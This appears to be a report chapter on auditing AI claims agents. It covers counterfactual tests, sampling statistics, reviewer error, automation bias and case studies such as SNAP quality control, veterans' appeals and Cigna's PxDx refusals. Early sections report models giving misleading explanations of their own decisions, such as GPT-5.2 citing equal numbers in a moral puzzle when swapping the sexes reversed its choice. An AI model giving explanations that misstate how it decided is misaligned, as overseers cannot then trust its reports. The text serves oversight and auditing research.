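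The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

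But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In one moral puzzle, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, explaining that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

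On the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Most misleading explanations therefore don't appear to be attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think models are mainly bad at describing how they use the most relevant facts. That is still a problem for the insurer, whose customers will mostly dispute the relevant facts, such as how worn the wheel was.

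### Changing one fact

The best argument that machines are easier to audit than people is that an auditor can change one fact in a case and ask the machine again. The researchers did this with the moral puzzle and found that GPT-5.2's explanation was misleading. Nobody can do the same with a human adjuster, because she remembers the traveller's file and will know what is being tested if she is asked to decide it again with a different surname. An insurer can send altered files to other adjusters, but it will learn about the department as a whole, not about her decision.

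With an agent, the insurer can change only the surname and keep the photograph, the policy and the description the same. If refusals fall, the surname affects the agent's decisions, regardless of the reason given in the letter.

An agent's stated reasons can suggest which facts to change in a test. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes changing the facts that a model's reasoning called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the agent cites scuffing as its reason for refusing, the insurer can supply a photograph without scuffing. If the agent still refuses, its explanation was at best incomplete.

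The test has to be repeated because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, answers and explanations can vary between runs on identical inputs. Suppose the agent refuses 70% of the time with one surname and 60% with another. With 100 runs for each surname, chance would typically shift the difference by about 7 points, so the result would be inconclusive. With 1,000 runs each, chance would shift it by only about 2 points. At the four cents a claim implied by the earlier estimate, those 2,000 runs would cost $80, which is a lot for checking one $180 claim but very little for finding out whether surnames affect an entire caseload.

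A clear result shows that the fact influences this version of the agent on this file, but somebody has to judge from the policy and the law whether it should. The agent should consider the age of the suitcase, for example, but not its owner's surname.

### Where these tests fail

Changing one fact at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose the agent refuses any claim for a suitcase that is over five years old or looks scuffed in the photograph, and the traveller's suitcase is both. If the insurer changes only the age, the agent still refuses because of the scuffing, and if it changes only the photograph, the agent still refuses because of the age. The two tests suggest that neither fact mattered. Mayne and colleagues criticise most earlier tests for this reason, and vary up to two features at once in their own.

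An altered file may also become inconsistent. If the insurer changes the suitcase's age from eight years to one but leaves a 2018 receipt in the file, the agent may refuse because the dates conflict. The insurer would then be measuring the agent's reaction to a suspicious file. If the insurer changes the receipt as well, the file is believable, but the test involves two changes.

Agents that look things up are harder still to test. By the time the traveller complains, the customer database contains the original refusal and her complaint. An agent that searches past claims would find both, so a replay with live data would no longer test the same case. The insurer can supply the stored search results instead, but if the test changes a fact, the agent may look up something it didn't the first time, and there will be no stored result to give it. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in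 advance how to handle requests that match nothing in the record. The test also needs a simulated payment system, or the agent might pay the traveller several times.

Software for such tests is immature. *NovaFabric* has an experimental mode for them. Changing a model response in this mode affects the rest of the run, but changing a tool result alters only the saved output, so Allianz couldn't use it to find out what its agents would have done if the weather service had reported no storm.

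Negotiations are harder to reconstruct. If a purchasing agent had opened at $8,000 instead of $8,500, the supplier would have replied differently, and no record contains that reply. A company can simulate the supplier's reply, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Testing a decision only after a customer complains may also be too late, because the vendor may have updated or retired the model by then. An insurer could avoid much of this problem by testing some claims on the day it decides them, while the model and data are unchanged. But it would have to choose which claims to test before knowing which customers would object.

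## What can checking a sample of decisions prove?

An insurer that can't tell which customers will object can randomly choose which claims to test. If every claim has the same chance of selection, nobody can steer reviewers towards the easy files. If we assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes, the insurer that decides 2,000,000 small claims a year can also calculate how far the error rate in the sample is likely to be from the rate across all those claims.

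### A sample with no errors

If reviewers decide 300 random claims afresh and agree with the agent every time, the agent may still have made mistakes on other claims. If its error rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 decisions are correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% at an error rate of 1%, and lower at any higher error rate. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. An insurer that calculated such a bound every year would set it below the true error rate in at most about one year in 20. When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives approximately the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of claims checked, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

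A manager at this insurer who truthfully reports that 300 checks found no errors still can't rule out 20,000 wrong decisions, or 1% of the total. With 3,000 clean checks, the bound would fall to 0.1%, or 2,000 wrong decisions. The size of the caseload barely affects the percentage. A small insurer with 20,000 claims would also get a bound of about 1% from 300 clean checks, but that would be only 200 claims.

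### Estimating an error rate

Reviewers usually find some errors, and the insurer then wants to know how precise its estimate is. The number of claims it needs is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the error rate it expects, *d* is the margin it will accept, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. To estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, it needs about 3,000 claims. If 2% of them are wrong, the insurer can put the total between 30,000 and 50,000 wrong decisions a year. At five minutes a claim and $40 an hour, the reviews would cost about $10,000, against $6.7 million for reading every file. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

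An insurer that reads far fewer than one claim in a hundred can estimate its overall error rate quite well, provided its reviewers can recognise an error. It will know much less about the error rate for any particular group of customers.

Suppose the agent misreads the date on receipts from one airline and therefore wrongly refuses one claim in 2,000, or 1,000 people a year. A sample of 300 claims has only a 14% chance of including at least one of these errors. The insurer would have to check about 6,000 claims for a 95% chance. A reviewer who found one case might correct it and move on. The insurer would learn of the other 999 only if somebody asked what had caused the error and then searched the agent's records for receipts from the same airline. This insurer has an advantage over one that employs human adjusters, whose files seldom show how they read a date.

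### Choosing where to look

An insurer can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing its claims into groups, called strata, and taking a random sample from each. Suppose the agent refuses 200,000 claims and pays 1,800,000, and that 8% of the refusals and 1% of the payments are wrong. A simple random sample of 3,000 claims would contain only about 300 refusals. The insurer could instead review 1,500 of each.

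| Claims | True error rate | Margin with a simple random sample of 3,000 | Margin with 1,500 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8% | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| Paid | 1% | ±0.4 points | ±0.5 points |
| All | 1.7% | ±0.5 points | ±0.5 points |

The estimate for refusals becomes more than twice as precise, and the overall estimate loses almost no precision. But the insurer has to weight the groups by their real sizes to estimate the overall error rate. Reviewers would find errors in about 135 of the 3,000 claims, or 4.5%, which can't be used as the overall rate because refusals' share of the sample is five times their share of all claims.

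A risk-based sample concentrates on claims with warning signs, such as a blurred photograph or a large amount. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way, but the insurer can estimate the overall error rate only if every claim had a known chance of selection above zero. If reviewers check one in 10 suspicious claims and one in 2,000 of the rest, each error they find in a suspicious claim counts as 10 errors in the estimate, and each error in another claim counts as 2,000. An insurer that never checks the unsuspicious claims cannot estimate their error rate, and the warning signs may not cover the same problems that the agent overlooks.

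Government agencies have long faced this choice. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) advises them to use samples that are representative and also let them examine particular sources of error. It describes how the US Social Security Administration once singled out judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits and reviewed their decisions. Lawsuits and political opposition ended that programme, partly because it threatened the judges' independence. An insurer can single out one version of an AI agent for review without that difficulty.

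### Errors with a shared cause

The sampling formulas still apply to last year's claims, even though a single agent's errors are often correlated. The formulas require the insurer to pick claims independently, but the errors themselves need not be independent. Suppose the agent wrongly decided 40,000 claims, or 2% of the total. Whether the cause was one misreading of "wear and tear" or 40,000 unrelated slips, each random pick has a 2% chance of being a wrongly decided claim, and a sample of 3,000 will contain about 60.

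Correlated errors do reduce precision if the insurer picks claims in batches, for example by reviewing everything that came in after a storm. The loss depends on the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims in a batch and *ρ* measures how alike the errors within a batch are (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). With batches of 50 and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so reviewing 3,000 claims would be about as informative as reviewing 280 chosen at random.

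The larger problem is predicting next year's error rate. Fifty adjusters change their habits slowly and at different times, so the department's error rate this year is a reasonable guide to the next. But when a vendor updates the model behind an agent, the same misreading can appear in every file overnight. A sample from January to June, however large, can't rule out an error rate of 6% in July. The claims may also change, because the policy wording is revised or a new kind of suitcase becomes popular. Rerunning a fixed set of old claims would help detect a change in the model, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles claims unlike any in the set.

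The insurer therefore has to keep sampling. If it reviews 250 claims a month and the error rate is 2%, it will find about five errors. A jump to 6% would produce about 15, which it would notice within a month. A rise to 3% would produce seven or eight, but the insurer would find eight or more in about one month in eight even if the rate were still 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise, it would need to review about 3,800 claims from before the change and 3,800 from after it. At 250 a month, the later sample would take 15 months to collect, during which the agent would make about 25,000 extra mistakes. The insurer would do better to review several thousand claims in the first week after any change it knows about.

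### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors and object to some sound decisions. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1%, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors but also wrongly flag 2% of its sound decisions. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 70 of them. They also flag 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. They therefore report 268 errors, a rate of 2.7%, although about three-quarters of the decisions they flagged were sound. A larger sample would make the insurer's estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be close to 2.7% rather than 1%.

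If the insurer knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the result is (2.68% − 2%) ÷ (70% − 2%), or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. The same report implies a true error rate of 1.7% if reviewers flag 1.5% of sound decisions, but only 0.3% if they flag 2.5%. The catch rate matters less, since any value from 60% to 80% would put the true error rate between about 0.9% and 1.2%. When errors are rare, nearly all decisions are sound, so flagging even a small share of the sound ones can produce more flags than the real errors do.

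The insurer could measure the false-flag rate by mixing claims it knows the agent decided correctly into the reviewers' work. But estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 such claims, and someone has to establish that the agent decided each one correctly. That may not be possible for judgments about wear and tear, because competent people disagree about them.

It takes less work to have a more careful second reviewer decide every flagged claim again. If the second reviewer is right, 70 of the 268 flagged claims are real errors. The first reviewers missed another 30, which are among the 9,732 claims they passed, so the second reviewer also has to check a random sample of those.

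Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 claims gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%, which allows for nearly 29,000 wrong decisions. Real reviewers can do worse than this illustrative 70%. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues tested misjudged almost two in five of the planted claims.

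### Correcting AI checks with a few human ones

An AI system can check far more claims than people can, but an insurer that relied on it alone would be using one fallible model to check another. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones. The insurer has the AI system check a large random sample of claims and people check a small one. It compares the AI and human verdicts on the small sample to estimate how far off the AI system's error rate is, then subtracts that difference from the rate the AI system found in the large sample.

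Suppose an AI checker reads 50,000 random claims, at about four cents each, and flags 2.3% of them. People then review 1,000 of the 50,000, chosen at random. They clear four claims that the checker flagged and find one that it missed, so the checker overcounts errors by 0.3 percentage points. The corrected error rate is 2.0%, with a margin of about 0.5 points. The human reviews alone would have given a margin of almost 0.9 points. Reaching the smaller margin with only human reviews would take about 3,600 reviews and cost $12,000, compared with about $5,300 for the two samples together. The 0.5-point margin is rough because it is based on only five disagreements between the checker and the reviewers.

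This estimate can be unbiased even if the checker is inaccurate. The checker may even share the agent's misreading of "wear and tear", since the human reviewers will find that misreading in their sample and the correction will account for it. But the correction adjusts the estimate to match the human verdicts, so any errors the reviewers make remain. The correction also applies only to the period the sample came from, and the insurer needs new human reviews after either model changes.

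An inaccurate checker can make the estimate less precise. If it disagreed with people on 5% of claims, the margin would grow to about 1.4 points, and the insurer would do better to ignore the checker. To avoid this, it can give the AI verdicts a weight, *b*, which it estimates from the claims that both have checked:

corrected rate = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the error rate people find in the small sample, *x* is the rate the checker finds in the same claims, and *X* is the rate the checker finds in the large sample. When *b* is 1, the formula gives the same 2.0% as before. When *b* is 0, it uses only the human reviews. The US government applies a formula of this form to food assistance, with state employees checking the large sample and federal employees reviewing the small one.

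### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Each state reviews a random sample of its cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews some of those again. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that states reviewed 45,467 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, out of a caseload of 22.2 million households. It also reports that federal staff reviewed about a third of the sampled cases again, whereas USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* gives the share as about half. The lower figure is more plausible, because no state had more than 428 cases in the federal sample in 2023.

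eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, the regulation that contains the formula, applies it to dollars. Suppose federal staff find an average overpayment of $20 in the cases they review. The state had found $15 in the same cases and $14 in its full sample, and *b* is 0.9. The corrected average is 20 + 0.9 × (14 − 15), or $19.10. If the average benefit is $200, the overpayment rate is about 9.6%. USDA does the same for underpayments and adds the two rates together, so they don't cancel.

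A SNAP review is much more thorough than five minutes with a claim file. Reviewers interview the household again and check its circumstances, and they get more time and information than the staff who made the original decision. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 a case. At that price, the insurer's sample of 3,000 would cost $6.6 million, almost as much as a quick look at every claim. Checking a suitcase claim takes less work than checking a household's finances, but an insurer that budgets for five minutes is probably paying for a second reading of the file rather than an independent investigation.

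USDA (2026) put the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). The department called this a modest decrease, but it could be due to chance. The average state's rate has a standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, of about 1.1 points. Even if the 53 agencies that run the programme counted equally, the difference between two national rates would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, more than the 0.31-point fall.

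The error rate leaves out some mistakes. In 2026, reviewers ignore any over- or underpayment of $58 or less. This materiality threshold makes sense for isolated errors, but it would hide the same small error repeated across many cases. If a software fault led a state to overpay a million households by $50 a month, the overpayments would total $600 million a year without changing the error rate. The rate also excludes wrongful denials of eligible people, which USDA measures separately.

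A state's rate is much less certain than the national one. A standard error of 1.1 points gives a 95% range about 4.4 points wide, and Alaska's range is about 15 points wide. From October 2027, states will nevertheless have to pay a share of benefits based on their measured rate: nothing below 6%, 5% of benefits from 6% up to 8%, 10% from 8% up to 10%, and 15% at 10% or above. Some states with very high rates will be temporarily exempt. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if Montana's measured rate for 2023 had been exactly right, a fresh sample would have had a 48% chance of putting the state in the band that pays nothing and a 52% chance of putting it in the 5% band. An older penalty, still in force, applies only when USDA is 95% confident that a state's rate exceeds 105% of the national rate, for at least the second year in a row.

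The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* reports that states have questioned whether samples averaging 1,000 cases a year are representative. A random sample of 1,000 is representative on average, however large the state, but it isn't precise enough for bands two points wide. Samples of 250 reviews each would also be too imprecise for an insurer to rank its agents or regional offices, and it might replace a good agent because of an unlucky sample.

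The people who run the reviews also have a financial reason to find fewer errors. The Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* reports the agency's admission that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, and to find a reason to drop the case from the sample if they couldn't. As a result, the agency received bonuses for accuracy for three years. Reviewers had objected, but a manager pressured them to comply. The Department of Justice's *Louisiana Department of Children and Family Services Agrees to Pay* describes the sixth settlement in the investigation, which had by then recovered over $36 million. Louisiana settled without a finding of liability.

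Dropping cases that contain errors is an effective way to cheat. If 100 of 1,000 cases are wrong and reviewers drop 50 of those, the measured error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. When a state completes less than 98% of its reviews, federal rules add a penalty to its error rate, equal to twice the missing share multiplied by the standard error. In this example 5% of cases are missing, so with a standard error of one percentage point, the penalty adds only 0.1 points.

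The federal reviews should have exposed some of this sooner, and it is not clear why they didn't. One possible reason is that they weren't fully independent. Under eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, federal staff judge a case from the household's file and the state reviewer's own records, and can choose whether to contact anyone. A state reviewer who left out an awkward fact could therefore mislead the federal review as well as the state one. After finding problems in 2014, the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that ran the programme, stopped publishing the annual rate for a time. Its *SNAP QC Update* gave a very preliminary estimate of between 4% and 7% for 2015, a far wider range than sampling alone would produce for a national figure.

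### Does quality review improve decisions?

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits. For years it picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of staff attorneys review them before they went out. When an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct it. The Board wanted to measure accuracy and to reduce remands, which are cases that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sends back.

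Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If review improved decisions, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed cases, or the court should have sent fewer back. Review had no appreciable effect on either, and with so many cases, a small sample can't plausibly explain that result.

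The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91–95% over the same period. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. That rate can't be applied to all the decisions reviewers passed, because people tend to appeal the weaker ones. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision badly, and the veteran may still lose. But if review had been removing the errors that lead the court to send cases back, the court should have sent back a smaller share of reviewed decisions than of unreviewed ones.

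The researchers blame the accuracy target. They say the team counted errors very leniently because reporting every error would have lowered the figure that the Board gave to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the Board used the programme to give its overseers an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, a co-author of both papers, had been in charge of the reviews.

The Board's later figures show how a correct margin of error can mislead. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under its newer appeals system, or 8.1%. From this sample, *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for Congress's auditor, the GAO, estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of all 23,529 decisions contained errors. That range accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for how the Board defines an error. Its reviewers counted only mistakes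 they considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree. If an independent lawyer would have found errors in twice as many decisions, the true number would be about 3,800, well above the range.

Judges were also free to ignore the memos, and the Board didn't track whether they corrected the errors. An update to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that judges must now reply in writing and record whether they accept the feedback.

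The 2019 study can't rule out that the possibility of review made judges more careful with all their cases. It compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions within the same Board, so if both had improved equally, it would have found no difference. But remand rates stayed high, so there is little reason to think this happened.

Reviewing an AI agent could work better, because the insurer can change how the agent handles every later claim by editing its instructions once, while the Board had to persuade its judges one by one. But a manager with an accuracy target can still tell reviewers to count only undebatable errors. A new instruction may also fix the cases in the sample while causing mistakes elsewhere. To test for such mistakes, the insurer could use the Board's design. It would apply the new instruction to a random half of incoming claims and have reviewers decide a sample from each half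 afresh, without telling them which version of the agent handled each claim.

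## Do human reviewers, or other AI systems, catch the mistakes?

An insurer can correct its estimates for the errors its reviewers miss, but only if it knows what share they miss. That share varies a great deal. In one large experiment, people missed 18% of one kind of AI error and 69% of another.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people expect to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

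In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether each figure was right. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them by hand and included errors of the kinds that language models make.

The workers caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were on every screen. A claims reviewer would probably also miss a misreading of "wear and tear" more often than a wrong date, because the misreading looks like an ordinary judgment.

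Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other workers did, but their overall accuracy was no lower because they also accepted more correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but also rejected more correct figures.

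Training doesn't reliably protect professionals from AI mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

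Experience seems to help people catch AI mistakes more than a course does. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. When the AI was wrong, its explanations cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But even the physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

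*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, so experiments on online workers may overstate the bias in experienced adjusters. But an insurer that gives small claims to an agent takes away some of the work through which adjusters gain that experience.

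### Rare errors and short reviews

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, or rarity effect, and know it well from airport baggage screening and radiology.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. A reviewer checking an agent that is wrong on 2% of claims would see errors a fifth as often as the students saw cancerous cells. Checking claims is a different task, and the experiments didn't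 go as low as 2%, but the trend suggests that the reviewer might miss many of the errors.

A majority vote can make this worse. If each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of errors, at least two of them will catch a given error only 35% of the time. An insurer would do better to reopen a claim whenever any reviewer objects, which would catch 78% of errors but also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound decisions, the three together will flag nearly 6%.

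Reviewers are also often short of time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the person sued never responded, so the court can rule for the company claiming the debt. Before it does, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds a page.

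The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. In 4% the court should have refused to rule, in 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% the company should first have corrected its paperwork. The law students who did the audit took 14 minutes a case, which suggests that four minutes isn't enough, though it doesn't prove that haste caused the court's errors. No AI had prepared these cases, so they also show how weak ordinary human review can be.

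### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna is accused of having its doctors refuse claims with almost no review. According to Medical Economics, its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system flags a bill when the test or treatment doesn't match what Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* recounts ProPublica's 2023 report that the doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica based its report on company documents and interviews.

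At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at the four minutes a case that the Los Angeles attorneys have. ProPublica also reported that the doctors could refuse a claim without opening the patient's file. If they signed refusals in batches, we can't tell from the average how long anyone looked at a particular claim, and the doctors may not have looked at many of the claims at all.

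Cigna calls the report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits that followed misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It has also called the California suit "baseless", as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. That last point concerns how widely Cigna uses the system, not what the doctors did with the claims that went through it.

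If Cigna's list of acceptable pairs is correct, applying it is much like checking a claim date, and a doctor has little to add. But the plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. If they are right, the signature would have misled an auditor, who would have assumed that a doctor had made a clinical judgment and seen no reason to check the list.

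The California suit has shrunk since the plaintiffs filed it in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of it go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the suit in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), after which two remained.

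By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can be a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' sign-offs amounted to review. A log of which files they opened, and for how long, would settle most of that question.

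### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the oversight required of them. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a tool it couldn't justify on its merits and reassure everyone that a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Green would make institutions responsible instead, by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting the tool.

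Green has since pointed to time pressure as well, saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Insurers give some support to his worry about false reassurance. The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a committee of US insurance regulators, record an August presentation by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. Imsirovic said that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, the answer he hears most consistently is that a human is in the loop. He said he mostly hears this in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation.

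Green's claim about what people can do looks too sweeping. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 child-protection cases, in which an algorithm gave workers real-time support as they decided which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Their simulations also suggest that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. But Green's objection still applies to any organisation that relies on reviewers it has never tested, and Imsirovic's account suggests there may be many such organisations.

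### What makes review work

One possible remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers decide a case before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this using more than 41,000 existing human judgments on ten tasks, including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It compared people who had seen the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Deciding separately gave more correct answers on every task, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person.

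When the AI was wrong, however, deciding separately did about 12 points worse than giving people the advice. If the first person made the same mistake as the AI, nobody looked again. If the first person was right, the tiebreaker still sided with the AI's wrong answer more than half the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. That overall result offers little reassurance to an insurer, which reviews claims mainly to find the ones its agent got wrong.

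A little algebra shows how good the people need to be. Suppose each claim has two possible outcomes, the agent is right with probability *a*, each person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

accuracy = *a*(2*p* − *p*²) + (1 − *a*)*p*²

The first term covers claims where the agent is right and at least one person agrees with it. The second covers claims where the agent is wrong and both people are right. If the agent is right 98% of the time and people are right 80% of the time, the combined accuracy is 95.4%, so the insurer has paid for reviews that make its decisions less accurate. With this agent, the procedure improves accuracy only if people are right more than 87.5% of the time.

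That standard may be hard to meet for "wear and tear". The insurer can meet it by having the second person investigate, perhaps by asking the traveller for a better photograph, instead of giving another quick opinion. This costs too much to do for every claim but is feasible for a sample.

Showing the AI's answer first can still work if the reviewer can check it quickly. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that takes each legal requirement in turn, recommends a verdict and highlights the relevant passage in the original file. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with it than without it. The gains were largest for requirements that take a lot of searching through documents. The students had more time than court staff do, so the results in a real court could differ. Reviewers can use a highlighted passage to confirm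 whether a debt is too old to sue over, but when the evidence is a photograph of a scuffed wheel, they still have to judge the damage themselves.

Planting known errors among the items under review helps reviewers catch errors that are rare. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app for labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images were tests with known answers, and people learned after each test whether they had been right. When half the test images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. This change raised the overall share of images showing cancerous cells only from 20% to 30%.

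An insurer could do the same by mixing 100 test claims, half of them wrongly decided, into every 200 real ones. A reviewer would then see about 54 errors in 300 claims instead of four in 200. This would take a third of the reviewers' time, and a second reviewer would have to clear the extra false alarms. But the insurer would learn what share of errors each reviewer catches. The planted errors should copy mistakes the agent has made, including misread rules, or the reviewers will only get better at spotting typing errors.

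Reviewers also need to be able to reject a decision. Imsirovic considers review meaningful if reviewers have the information, time and authority to question a result. He also told the NAIC group that a company should be able to point to a real case that one of its staff had disputed, altered or halted. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests the smaller precaution of making a refusal as easy to overrule as to approve. If approving it takes one click and overruling it requires a form, some reviewers will approve it to avoid the form.

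Records of how often reviewers overrule an agent can reveal which reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. If an agent is wrong on 2% of claims and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer should overrule it about ten times in every 1,000 claims. A reviewer who has approved 1,000 in a row is either checking a much more accurate agent or not checking. The organisation could find out which by planting errors among the agent's decisions and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

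### Using one model to check another

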